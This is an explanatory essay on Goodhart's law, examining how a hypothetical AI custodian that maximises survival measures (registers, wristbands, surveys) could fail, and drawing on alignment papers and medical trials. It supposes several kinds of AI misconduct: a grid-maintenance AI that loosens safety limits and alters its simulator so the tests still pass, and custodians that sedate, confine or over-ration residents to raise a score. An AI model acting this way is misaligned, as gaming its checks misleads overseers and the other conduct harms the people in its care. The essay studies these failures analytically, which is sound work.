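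Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2019), in *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*, accept Wachter's objection to the size of the errors in Newman's model but agree with Newman that even rare errors can create a false slowdown in death rates. They point out that the study gave much less detail about how ages were checked for people aged 105 to 109. The Italian data show a dip in the death rate at exactly 100, which they think probably comes from people in their nineties rounding up their age.

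A similar argument concerns the "blue zones", places such as parts of Sardinia and Okinawa that are famous for long lives. Austad and Pes (2025), in *The validity of Blue Zones demography*, argue that researchers can usually eliminate errors by checking several independent documents against each other. *Supplementary Note 3*, another defence of these regions, concedes that false ages above 110 are a problem but says hardly anyone in the blue zones is reported to be that old.

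Newman replies that the documents often aren't independent, because officials copy the age from one to the next. In a passage reprinted in Fight Aging!'s *The Broad Prevalence of Bad Epidemiological Data for Exceptional Human Life Expectancy* (2026), he asks demographers, "if you cannot detect particular errors, how do you know that they are rare?" The question is fair, but the Italian volumes are a partial answer, because the way an office keeps its records can rule out some errors even without a physical test of age.

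The two sides sometimes count different things. Newman says that 82 per cent of Japan's recorded centenarians turned out in 2010 to be dead. *Το μυστικό για να ζήσετε περισσότερο από έναν αιώνα*, a Greek news article from Newsbeast, reports that he cites 234,354 people on family registers whom nobody could find, while other researchers say that only about 600 people were truly missing. Both figures could be right if most of the untraced entries were old records that nobody used to count centenarians. Newman also blames fraud by relatives who collect a dead person's pension.

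### Very large errors

In the normal model, very large errors are so rare that they hardly matter, but other measures have errors that are usually small and occasionally enormous. Large values become rare much more slowly in a power law, which has a heavy tail, than in a normal distribution, which has a light one. Under a power law with an exponent of 2.5, for example, an error twice as large is only about 5.7 times as rare, whatever the original size.

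El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a goal whose value is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. They add an independent error and select only options whose measured value is above a threshold. With exponential errors, which become rarer by a fixed factor with each unit increase in size, raising the threshold helps at first and then stops helping. If the average error is 0.1, an option worth 1 is about 22,000 times as likely to pass as an option worth 0, and this ratio is the same for every threshold above 1. The average goal value of the selected options settles at 0.9.

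If errors follow a power law, raising the threshold for selection eventually erases the gains from selecting. With an exponent of 2.5, an option worth 1 is only 1.3 times as likely as an option worth 0 to pass a threshold of 10, and only 1.03 times as likely to pass a threshold of 100. At the higher threshold, almost every option that passes does so because of a huge error, and the average goal value falls back towards 0.5, the average the overseer would get by choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution, safely selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995 between the measure and the goal.

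Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classify the possible outcomes by what happens as the threshold rises:

- Benign: among the selected options, the correlation between measure and goal fades to zero, but the goal still rises to its maximum.
- Weak: the expected value of the goal stays below its maximum.
- Strong: the expected value of the goal falls to its minimum.

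The earlier paper uses "strong" for any case where the goal and the measure become negatively correlated among the selected options. The fall back to 0.5 is therefore strong by that definition but only weak by the newer one.

Measurement error does little harm when the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error. When the two are independent, Majka and El-Mhamdi get the same fraction as the formula at the start of this section. Their strong case requires errors that depend on the goal, with worse options tending to have larger errors, so that selecting for a high score picks out the worst options. In that model, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, the opposite of what one would expect from the results for independent errors.

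Several of these results do not carry over to a yes-or-no goal. In the benign result, the goal rises without limit, but a person is either alive or dead. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which selection makes the goal infinitely bad, which requires a goal with no lower limit, but the settlement cannot have fewer than zero survivors. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove their strong result for a goal with no upper limit, so it does not apply directly either.

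The results for a goal between 0 and 1 do have a counterpart for life and death, as long as the measure is an open-ended score. Suppose each resident gets a vitality score equal to 1 if they are alive and 0 if they are dead, plus an independent error. By Bayes' rule,

odds(alive | M ≥ m) = odds(alive) × P(ξ ≥ m − 1) / P(ξ ≥ m)

With normal errors, the ratio on the right grows without limit as m rises, so a high enough score makes it almost certain that the resident is alive. With exponential errors, the ratio levels off. With power-law errors, it falls towards 1, and the overseer learns nothing from an extremely high score beyond the fact that 99 per cent of residents are alive. The ratio can't fall below 1, so when errors are independent, a high score never lowers the chance that the resident is alive below 99 per cent.

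Errors that depend on whether the person is alive can mislead far more. If a wristband on a corpse occasionally malfunctions and sends a huge score, and a wristband on a living person never does, everybody with a huge score is dead. A simple flag is safer in this respect because its error is never larger than one. A register of 10,000 names falls in between. Its error can't exceed 10,000, but if a few registers are wrong by thousands, an overseer who picks the highest count out of a great many will probably pick one of those.

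### Noise in the three measures

Registers mostly err by keeping dead people on the list, because a clerk has to hear about a death before removing a name. Newman noted in 2018 that India and Pakistan still recorded fewer than half of all deaths. These errors all inflate the count of the living, so they don't cancel out in a larger population.

Wristbands are more likely to make a living person look dead, for instance when one slips off or cold hands weaken the signal. Their readings can also be less accurate for some groups. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining red and infrared light into the skin and measuring how much the blood absorbs. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the devices tend to read too high on people with darker skin.

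Suppose the wristbands read 3 percentage points too high for 2,000 dark-skinned residents and are right on average for the other 8,000. The average error across the settlement is only 0.6 points, but if the custodian sends help whenever a reading drops below 90 per cent, a dark-skinned resident gets none until their true level drops below 87. The error has almost no effect on this week's count of the living, but residents could die by next week because help came too late.

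Surveys are the noisiest of the three. Moods change from week to week, and people use the scale differently. One resident may save 10 for the best day of their life, while another answers 10 whenever nothing hurts. Averaging over many weeks removes most of the error caused by changing moods, but none of the error caused by differences in how people use the scale.

Suppose real wellbeing has a variance of 1, and mood and scale habits each add an error variance of 0.5. For a single week, the fraction in the regressional formula is 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5. If each week's mood is independent of the others, averaging fifty weeks of answers reduces the error variance from mood to 0.01, but the fraction only rises to 1/(1 + 0.01 + 0.5), or about 0.66. The overseer can avoid most of the remaining error by comparing each resident's answers with their own earlier ones, as long as their scale habits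 stay the same. This comparison shows whether a resident is getting better or worse, but not which of two residents is worse off.

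## What happens when a survival measure is pushed as far as it will go?

A good reading can mislead an overseer even when there is no measurement error, because the usual link between a measure and survival may hold only under the conditions in which somebody checked it. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pressure moves the measure beyond those conditions.

### Two ways for the link to break

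Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms of extremal Goodhart. In one, the overseer's model of how the proxy relates to the goal is too simple, so it is accurate within the familiar range but not outside it. In the other, the relation itself changes at some point because a different mechanism begins to determine it.

Resting pulse can illustrate the overly simple model. As a made-up example, let a resident's yearly risk of death, in per cent, depend on their resting pulse p as follows:

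r(p) = 0.2 + (p − 55)² / 1000

The risk is about 0.2 per cent at 60 beats a minute and 1.4 per cent at 90. An overseer who has only seen pulses between 60 and 90 might draw a straight line through those two points, and within that range the line is never wrong by more than a quarter of a percentage point. But at 20 beats a minute the line gives an impossible risk of minus 1.4 per cent, while the true risk is 1.4 per cent, the same as at 90. A custodian that trusted the line and slowed everyone's heart would save lives until it reached 55 beats a minute, but slowing hearts further would increase deaths.

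A ventilator changes what a normal blood oxygen reading means. In a person who breathes unaided, a normal reading shows that the brain stem is working, because breathing stops without it. A ventilator removes that link, as it did in Adriana Smith's case. An overseer could fit a perfect model to millions of readings from people who breathe unaided and still not know what a normal reading means for someone on a ventilator. More data from the ordinary range would improve the pulse model a little but would never reveal the switch to a machine.

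### The three measures at their extremes

Suppose a custodian must maximise the headcount and keeps an honest register. If the settlement produces R units of food a day and each person needs at least c units to survive, it can feed at most R/c people. If the 10,000 residents now eat four times the minimum, the custodian can raise the population to 40,000 by putting everyone on minimum rations. It can then lower the minimum by keeping people in bed. An adult who stays in bed needs roughly a quarter less energy than one who moves around normally, so the same food could support about 53,000 people.

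In most settlements, a growing population is a sign that people have enough to eat, but when there are nearly as many people as the harvest can feed, further growth leaves no food to spare. If the harvest then falls by 1 per cent and the custodian shares the food evenly, every resident is underfed.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what a very powerful AI would do if it were given the welfare targets that economists commonly use. An AI that maximised total welfare would create as many people as possible, with lives barely worth living, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. An AI that maximised average welfare would prefer a small population, and might achieve it by anything from birth control to killing. An AI that maximised a headcount would have no reason to stop adding people when another life would be worth nothing to the person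 living it, as one maximising total welfare would. It would continue until it couldn't keep another body alive.

For vital signs, the extreme is perfect steadiness. Steadier readings are better up to a point, since they mean fewer fevers and racing hearts, but healthy readings still vary. The pulse rises on the stairs and falls during sleep, and even at rest the heart speeds up slightly with each breath in. Doctors treat the loss of this small variation as a bad sign in heart patients. To remove all variation, the custodian would have to keep residents in bed, then sedate them, then control their breathing by machine. If the overseer required steady readings but forgot to require normal ones, a dead body at room temperature would score highest because its readings would not change.

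The survey result is highest when every resident answers 10 every week. Within the ordinary range, people who feel better are often healthier, but distress also protects them. Pain makes people pull a hand out of a fire or see a doctor, and those born unable to feel it often suffer serious injuries without noticing. A resident with a burst appendix who answered 10 would be in more danger than one who answered 2. Growiec and Prettner's list of dangers includes an addictive drug that makes people blissful and eventually kills them. If people invent the drug only after the AI's values are fixed, the AI may count it as another good thing to supply.

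Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, combined two of these extremes in remarks to The Telegraph. According to HotHardware's *Oxford Professor Says Future AI Could Enslave Humans*, he warned that a system told to keep humans safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". He added that a system told to prevent human suffering could kill everybody.

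If the custodian did this to the settlement, the register would correctly show 10,000 living residents. Heroin slows breathing, so the wristband readings would look normal only if the custodian chose the doses carefully or ventilated everyone. Residents who could still answer the survey might well choose 10. As with permanent sedation, the residents would survive in a way none of them had accepted beforehand.

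A survival target rules out Armstrong's other example, because dead people don't count as survivors, but it still allows the concrete coffins. The heroin becomes optional, since the target doesn't require people to be happy. Armstrong was illustrating a danger, not predicting a design. Sealed concrete might be a poor choice for a system that needed to reach its patients quickly, but a well-equipped hospital ward with locked doors would meet the same target.

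### The last 0.06 percentage points

A measure can be perfectly accurate and still absorb everything else people could have had. Let the settlement have 100 units of resources a year, and let each resident's yearly risk of death be

r(s) = 0.02 × 2^(−s/10)

where s is the number of units the custodian spends on safety. Without any spending the risk is 2 per cent, and every ten units halve it.

| Units spent on safety | Yearly risk of death | Deaths a year among 10,000 | Units left for everything else |
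|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 200 | 100 |
| 10 | 1% | 100 | 90 |
| 50 | 0.0625% | 6.25 | 50 |
| 90 | 0.004% | 0.4 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.002% | 0.2 | 0 |

The first ten units of spending save 100 lives a year, and the last ten save about one life every five years. Raising spending from fifty units to a hundred lowers the risk by only about 0.06 percentage points. A custodian that maximises survival spends the second fifty because each extra unit still lowers the risk a little. It leaves nothing for schools, music or anything else that doesn't keep people alive.

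The custodian's choice has some merit, because small yearly differences in risk add up. If this were the only cause of death, a resident would have a 94 per cent chance of surviving a century at fifty units and a 99.8 per cent chance at a hundred. Over 10,000 years, the chances would be 0.2 per cent and 82 per cent.

Somebody who also wanted to enjoy those years would stop much earlier. Suppose other causes of death add a fixed 2 per cent a year, and a year's value is the square root of the units left over, so that the first few units matter most. A resident then lives for about 1/(r(s) + 0.02) more years on average, and the value of those years is

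V(s) = √(100 − s) / (r(s) + 0.02)

This value is 250 with no safety spending. It peaks at about 372 when the custodian spends 31 units, then falls to 343 at 50 units and to zero at 100. An overseer who had seen only budgets below 31 units would have found that more safety spending always made life better overall.

Growiec and Prettner model a similar trade-off for humanity, in which a richer economy creates more dangers. In one version, the rate of extinction risk is ε log C, where C is consumption as a multiple of the bare minimum and ε is a constant for how dangerous growth is. The risk is zero when C is 1, so a system that maximised only survival would keep everyone at the bare minimum forever. Their welfare function assigns zero value both to a year at that level and to a year after extinction, so perfect survival at the bare minimum is worth no more than extinction. This result depends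 on where they set the zero point, and many people who live close to subsistence would presumably reject it.

They also cite a related model by Aschenbrenner and Trammell, in which humanity escapes eventual extinction only if the share of output it gives up for safety approaches 100 per cent fast enough. If the economy grows quickly, the amount left over can still grow even as its share of output shrinks. The settlement has a fixed 100 units, so the amount left over disappears.

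### What happens to whatever the target leaves out

The safety budget is one case of a general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). The paper describes a state of the world, s, by L attributes, and the designer's utility U rises with every one of them. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. The proxy rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest, and the machine may take any path that eventually brings the proxy to its highest possible value.

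The paper first proves that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

Pushing an omitted attribute to its lowest level need not be a disaster, because that level may be harmless. The paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which the result is disastrous. For any level of utility, however low, if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, maximising the proxy eventually pushes the designer's utility to that level or below it, whichever attributes the designer put in the proxy and whatever algorithm the machine uses. This holds exactly when the set of possible states above each level of utility is compact, which roughly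 means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or bad. Diminishing returns usually have this effect, because each further gain in one attribute is worth less while the losses elsewhere continue.

In one example, the designers of a website that recommends content value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety and the wellbeing of the community, but their proxy includes only two of these. Whichever two they choose, total utility rises at first as the proxy is optimised, then levels off and falls. A designer who watched only the early stage would conclude that the proxy worked.

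A survival target omits almost everything, so the theorem suggests that maximising one could be harmful. How harmful depends partly on how low the omitted attributes can fall. Leisure can fall only to zero, but pain can become very severe without killing anyone. The harm also depends on whether the proxy can keep rising. Once all 10,000 present residents are alive, their number can't go any higher, so a custodian that maximised only this week's count would gain nothing by taking more resources. The chance that they will all be alive next year can nearly always rise a little, so a custodian that maximised that chance would match the theorem's assumptions much more closely.

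Growiec and Prettner adapt the theorem to a case in which the omission is fatal. People's consumption consists of two parts, C₁ and C₂, but the AI's objective includes only C₁. Its resources follow

K̇ = Y − C₁ − C₂ − δK

where Y is output, K is the stock of capital, K̇ is the rate at which that stock grows and δ is the rate at which it wears out. Every unit of C₂ uses up output and adds nothing to the AI's score, so the AI cuts it to the minimum, typically zero. If C₂ is leisure, people merely have worse lives. Growiec and Prettner's examples are fresh water, particular nutrients, oxygen and bearable temperatures, so in their version everybody dies.

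The deaths may come late. Supplying C₁ without C₂ may require a technology that does not exist yet, in which case people live, and the proxy appears safe, until the AI discovers it.

### What a living body needs

The best argument for a survival target is that it covers necessities nobody has listed. A custodian that really aims to keep people alive has to supply oxygen, water, food and warmth, as well as things its overseer has never heard of. Sailors died of scurvy for centuries before anyone identified vitamin C. A list of nutrients from that time would have left it out, but the target "keep the sailors alive" would have given a capable system a reason to find it. The same reasoning applies to working reactors, a tolerable climate and the absence of nuclear war.

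Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model assumes that C rises with every attribute, so lowering one attribute never makes a possible state impossible. This is reasonable for leisure or variety, but it is false for oxygen if living people are another attribute, because 10,000 residents cannot live without oxygen. Their theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a system that maximises survival to remove the oxygen.

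This protection covers only what the body needs, in whatever form is easiest to supply. A machine that adds oxygen directly to the blood can replace the lungs for a time, a drip can replace meals, and a heated box can replace shelter. The custodian has no reason to provide a view, a choice of work or the freedom to leave. It also has no reason to prevent boredom, which does not stop the heart and is Yudkowsky's best-known example of a value that a designer might overlook.

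Some less tangible goods also affect survival. Lonely people tend to die younger than people with friends, so if loneliness is part of the cause, the custodian has a reason to provide company. That reason lasts only until the custodian finds an easier way to prevent the deaths, perhaps a drug that blocks the physical effects of loneliness. This is the same delay as in Growiec and Prettner's model, with company in place of water. A survival target protects each good only while people need it to survive, and a very capable system is likely to reduce the number of goods they need.

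The argument is also about survival itself, so it applies only partly to a measure of survival. An entry in the register needs electricity but not oxygen. A wristband reading, unless someone fakes the signal, needs a warm wrist with blood flowing through it. This rules out most ways of destroying the environment, but it doesn't rule out the loss of the brain. A survey answer needs something that can choose a number. A custodian that maximises one of these measures has a reason to maintain the air only while it has no easier way to produce the reading.

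### Would almost any goal kill everyone?

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) define "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" as the hypothesis that almost any goal somebody might specify, "pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity". They do not claim that it is true. Their version concerns only unlimited optimisation, so it does not predict how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous, or whether anyone will build such a system.

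They set out what they regard as a representative argument for the hypothesis:

- Attempts to specify what people value will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness", "humans" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
- A wrongly specified goal gives a system reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource.
- Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. People may also object to the disruption, which could give the system a reason to kill them first.
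- Restrictions on what the system may do will fail if it is powerful enough. It could work through people or organisations, build other machines, dismantle the restrictions, or act in ways nobody foresaw.

Survival seems to be a counterexample to the hypothesis. If the goal is that some humans exist, no state without humans can be the best one. Humans die when the physical conditions they depend on are disrupted, so the system now has a reason to avoid disrupting them. People who object can still get in the system's way, but it has to confine or sedate them rather than kill them all. The hypothesis covers "virtually any" goal, so it could be true even if this one is an exception.

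It is less clear whether anyone can give a system that goal. The two concepts that a survival target needs, "humans" and "being alive", are among the three that Kovarik and colleagues describe as hard to define. As the register and the frozen embryos showed, an empty settlement can satisfy a careless definition. Survival is therefore an exception to the hypothesis only if the overseer can define it in a way that still works under unlimited optimisation. That is probably easier than defining a good life, because it involves fewer concepts, but even people who aren't looking for loopholes disagree about the legal definition of death.

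Formal models can't settle the matter yet. Kovarik and colleagues list conditions that a model must meet before it can help to evaluate the argument. Notions such as "human" and "harm" must not be basic ingredients of the model, because it has to capture how hard they are to define. A system in the model must also be able to take apart almost anything in its environment, and some outcomes must represent extinction. A rigorous proof would also require a model simple enough for experts to find a nearly optimal strategy.

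The safety budget does not meet the first of these conditions, because "risk of death" is only a number in it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does not meet it either, because it takes the valued attributes as given. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model meeting all the conditions would be extremely complicated. If they are right, the danger could be real even though current scientific methods could not detect it.

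### How much a safe objective has to specify

A more recent paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), proves a theorem about catastrophe rather than extinction. The paper studies objectives that score outcomes regardless of how an agent brought them about. These include headcounts, vital signs and survey results, but not training a system to copy human actions.

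In their model, the designer's true preferences give every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer writes a proxy for these preferences once, before the agent learns how likely each course of action is to lead to each outcome. The agent then takes the course of action with the highest expected proxy score.

The paper defines catastrophe by comparing two kinds of agent. The first knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes, so it is useless but fairly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays on the floor. The best average result from such an agent is called the contemporary value. The second is very capable but pursues a goal unrelated to the designer's wishes. It is much worse, because it may rearrange the whole world to suit that goal. Its best average result is called the primordial value. The paper sets a safety threshold, V†, between the two values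 and calls any average result below it catastrophic, whether or not anyone dies.

To reach the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the designer's preferences:

bits ≥ (1/a) × D(V†, v)

Here v is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and v. It measures how different the two probability distributions are, and it grows as v approaches zero. For each outcome, there is an average chance that a fully informed agent could bring it about, and the attainability, a, is the highest of these averages.

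Attainability matters because any single good outcome the designer asks for may be impossible. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the designer needs a list of about a million good ones to have a reasonable hope that at least one is possible.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that a realistic objective might need millions or billions of terabytes, but the figure depends heavily on v. If V† is 0.5, v is 0.001 and attainability is one in a billion, D is about 4 bits and the requirement is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. For D to reach one terabyte, v would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. That is conceivable if an outcome is a long record of observations, because nearly all possible records are noise. But the information needed to pick out a safe outcome depends on what fraction of outcomes are safe. Marklund and colleagues start from the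 length of a full description of one outcome, which is the right figure only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

The theorem also rests on two strong assumptions. The set of results that the agent can achieve must be independent of what the designer likes. The value of each outcome must also be an independent draw from the same distribution, so the agent can't learn anything about one outcome's value from another's. The second assumption is plainly unrealistic, as the paper acknowledges. The paper proves another version in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and the groups' values are independent of each other. The paper argues that the requirement could remain huge even then, because a group may be no easier to achieve than a single outcome within it.

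That second version is encouraging for a designer who wants only survival. There would be just two groups of outcomes, those in which people are alive and those in which they aren't. In today's world the first is easy to achieve, so the attainability is close to 1 and a few bits are enough. But this assumes that the agent already knows which outcomes belong in which group. The designer still has to explain what counts as a living human, and the theorem does not include the information needed for that explanation.

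Most designers want more than survival, and a survival target captures very little of the rest. If the theorem's conditions held, a capable enough agent with such a target would produce a catastrophe in the paper's sense, possibly one in which everybody is still alive. But the conditions fit this case badly, because nearly everyone prefers most outcomes in which people live to most outcomes in which they die, and the theorem does not allow for this pattern. A survival target may therefore do considerably better than the theorem implies, at least by excluding outcomes in which nobody survives.

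One example shows why correcting failures one at a time may not be enough. An AI maintains the software of a power grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. The grid's record improves while the danger of a huge blackout grows. A designer who noticed this could forbid it, but couldn't list every other way to game the score in advance.

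Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under some conditions, a proxy with very little information can improve on the contemporary value if the agent optimises it only weakly. Their catastrophe theorem covers an agent that fully optimises a fixed objective, and they leave open when the theorem applies to systems that stop learning before deployment.

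## What happens when the measure moves but the thing it measures does not?

If a drug has slowed the resident's heart to an ordinary 65 beats per minute, a good wristband will report the pulse correctly, but the reading will be poor evidence of health. This is causal Goodhart, in which somebody changes the proxy in a way that does not change the goal. It can happen without measurement error, extreme values or bad faith. Everyone in the cases below, including the custodian, is trying to keep people alive.

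### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three versions of this failure. The intervention can act on a cause that the goal and the measure share, on a link in the causal chain between them, or on the measure itself.

Illness can cause both a fast pulse and death, so a resident's pulse helps predict their risk of death even if the pulse itself does no harm. If the custodian cures every illness it can find, pulses fall and fewer people die. But the remaining differences in pulse come from coffee, anxiety and climbing stairs, so lowering pulses further would save nobody.

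Suppose M = X + e₁ and G = X + e₂, where X is the shared cause and e₁ and e₂ are independent errors. If X has a variance of 1 and each error has a variance of 0.5, the correlation between M and G is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If the custodian raises everybody to the same high value of X, both M and G rise on average, but their correlation falls to zero.

The same is true of the survey. Good health makes people feel better and live longer, so better clinics raise both the residents' answers and the survival rate. Once the clinics have improved, differences between residents' answers mostly reflect mood and temperament. For the register, a shared cause is the number of people who have moved in, because a settlement that admits more people has more living residents and more names on its register. If the overseer compares settlements that each admitted exactly 10,000 people, the registers differ only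 in how many deaths the clerks have recorded, so a longer register may mean that the settlement is healthier or that its clerk is slower to record deaths.

In the second version, an infection causes a fever and the wristband transmits the temperature. If the custodian adds a fever-reducing drug to everyone's breakfast to make them comfortable, the readings return to normal while the infections continue, and the settlement loses the alarm that would have sent a nurse. The custodian may fully understand this. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal failures do not depend on a mistaken view of how the variables are related, because the intervention itself breaks the relation.

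The register depends on a chain of events too. A resident dies, a doctor sends a notice, and the clerk strikes off the name. If the custodian excuses doctors from paperwork so that they can spend more time with patients, the dead stay on the register. In the survey, people's health affects how they feel, which affects the number they choose. The mood-lifting drug in the water acts directly on how they feel.

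The measure can also change while what it measures stays the same. To reduce false alarms from loose wristbands, engineers might program the system to fill any gap in the signal with the last good reading. If a resident's heart then stops, the system still shows a pulse of 65. A clerk who restores an old copy of the register after a computer fault may put forty dead residents back on the list. Survey staff might change the question from "How well do you feel?" to "How well do you feel, considering the circumstances?", and the average score would probably rise.

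When Garrabrant introduced this class of failure in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, he had trouble finding realistic examples because he thought people usually avoid such naive errors. He used the example of someone who eats caviar to become rich. Medicine has better examples, in which well-trained doctors aimed treatment at a measurement and their patients did no better or died.

### Irregular heartbeats

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and these beats are a warning sign of sudden death. According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, doctors therefore prescribed drugs to suppress them, without evidence that the drugs prevented deaths. It was plausible that they would, since an extra beat might set off a fatal rhythm.

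In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack improved survival. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, patients entered the trial between six days and two years after a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so by that measure the treatment worked in everyone they compared.

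The researchers stopped testing two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, early. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs (8.3 per cent) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent).

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
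| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports one-year survival of 90 per cent on the drugs and 95 per cent on placebo. Most of the extra deaths were of the kind the drugs were supposed to prevent. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and new heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so a study that tracked only those would have missed the harm.

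A shared cause could explain why the drugs failed to help. If a damaged heart produces both the extra beats and the sudden deaths, suppressing the beats leaves the damage unchanged. A shared cause does not explain why more people died, so the drugs must also have affected survival in some other way, which the researchers could not identify. The result applies to a particular group of patients, but *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since extended it to other heart conditions without direct evidence.

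The extra beats were still a reasonable way to identify high-risk patients, but problems began when doctors tried to remove the beats.

### Blood sugar in intensive care

Severe illness makes the body resist insulin and produce more glucose, so very sick patients tend to have high blood sugar. They are also more likely to die. *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* describes a 2001 trial of 1,548 surgical patients at one hospital. Doctors used insulin to lower blood sugar to near-normal levels, and fewer patients died. A second trial at the same hospital, with 1,200 non-surgical patients, found no reduction in deaths. Many professional bodies recommended this tight control anyway. An American programme for improving surgery also adopted it as a measure of hospital quality, according to *Quantity Over Quality*.

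*Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) reported the largest test, a trial known as NICE-SUGAR. The trial randomly assigned 6,104 patients in 42 hospitals to one of two blood sugar targets, either 81 to 108 milligrams per decilitre or 180 and below. Levels averaged 115 in the first group and 144 in the second, so the measure moved as intended, although many patients in the first group stayed somewhat above their target range. But within 90 days 829 of 3,010 patients (27.5 per cent) had died under tight control, against 751 of 3,012 (24.9 per cent) under the looser target, or about one extra death for every 38 patients under tight control.

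Dangerously low blood sugar occurred in 6.8 per cent of the tightly controlled patients and 0.5 per cent of the others. Finfer and colleagues could not tell whether the harm came from these episodes, which are an obvious possible cause, or from the lower average blood sugar, the extra insulin or some feature of the trial. They noted that a trial aimed at a risk factor tests a complex treatment, which can have large effects on patients besides its effect on that factor.

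Later evidence makes the increase in deaths less certain. Adigbli, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A patient-level meta-analysis of intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*, pooled the records of about 14,000 patients from several trials. In hospital, 27.3 per cent died under tight control and 26.8 per cent under conventional control, a difference that chance could easily produce. Dangerously low blood sugar was 3.4 times as likely under tight control. The trials show that doctors lowered blood sugar substantially without saving lives, but they leave open whether tight control increases deaths.

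Other treatments have had similar results. The ACCORD trial tested intensive treatment aimed at near-normal long-term blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. *A Patient- and Function-Centric Model/Approach for Hypoglycemia Management in Older Adults* reports that the researchers stopped the intensive treatment early because of excess deaths from any cause. The SERVE-HF trial tested a machine that supports breathing at night in heart-failure patients whose breathing kept stopping during sleep. More of the patients who received the machine died of heart and circulatory disease, according to *Effects of Adaptive Servo-Ventilation on Nocturnal Ventricular Arrhythmia in Heart Failure Patients*.

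These cases are famous because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often treating a measure fails. Lowering high blood pressure, for example, does prevent strokes and deaths. But before the trials, the treatments that failed also had a good correlation and a plausible explanation to support them.

### Satisfied patients

The evidence on people's own reports is weaker. The most relevant study is about satisfaction with medical care, which is only loosely comparable to the settlement's survey because it measures what people think of their doctors rather than how well they feel.

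*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national American survey of 51,946 adults. Respondents reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their care from 0 to 10. The researchers had death records for 36,428 of these people, of whom 1,396 died during an average follow-up of 3.9 years. After adjusting for age, income, insurance, existing illness and earlier use of health care, they found that the most satisfied quarter died at a rate 26 per cent higher than the least satisfied quarter (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 53 per cent). The most satisfied also spent 8.8 per cent more on health care in the following year.

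Fenton and colleagues suggest that patients are more satisfied when doctors agree to their requests for tests and treatments of little benefit, and that some of the extra treatment does harm. If so, a hospital that rewarded doctors for high ratings could increase deaths.

The study was observational, so it can't show that satisfaction, or anything doctors did to earn it, caused the deaths. Seriously ill people may depend more on their doctors, come to value them more and also die sooner. Fenton and colleagues tried to allow for this by leaving out people who rated their health as poor and had at least three chronic diseases, and the excess mortality rose to 44 per cent. The most satisfied patients also reported better health on average, which counts against the explanation that they were sicker, although a questionnaire can miss how sick somebody is.

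Within months, *Satisfied to Death* (2012), a critical letter by Friedberg, Safran and Schneider, proposed several methodological explanations for the result. Xu and colleagues later reanalysed the same data. According to slides from UCLA, they separated deaths that medical care might have prevented from those it could not, and considered the time between a patient's rating and death. Timing matters because more than half of the deaths came over two years after the only rating that Fenton's team had used. A follow-up by the original group, *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (2019), acknowledged that the first study included few deaths and that critics thought it adjusted too little for illness.

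If unnecessary treatment pleases patients, doctors who provide more of it should get better ratings. *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* found no meaningful link between the two, though that study was also observational. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014) reviewed earlier work and concluded that better experiences of care tend to go with better clinical outcomes and greater safety in hospitals.

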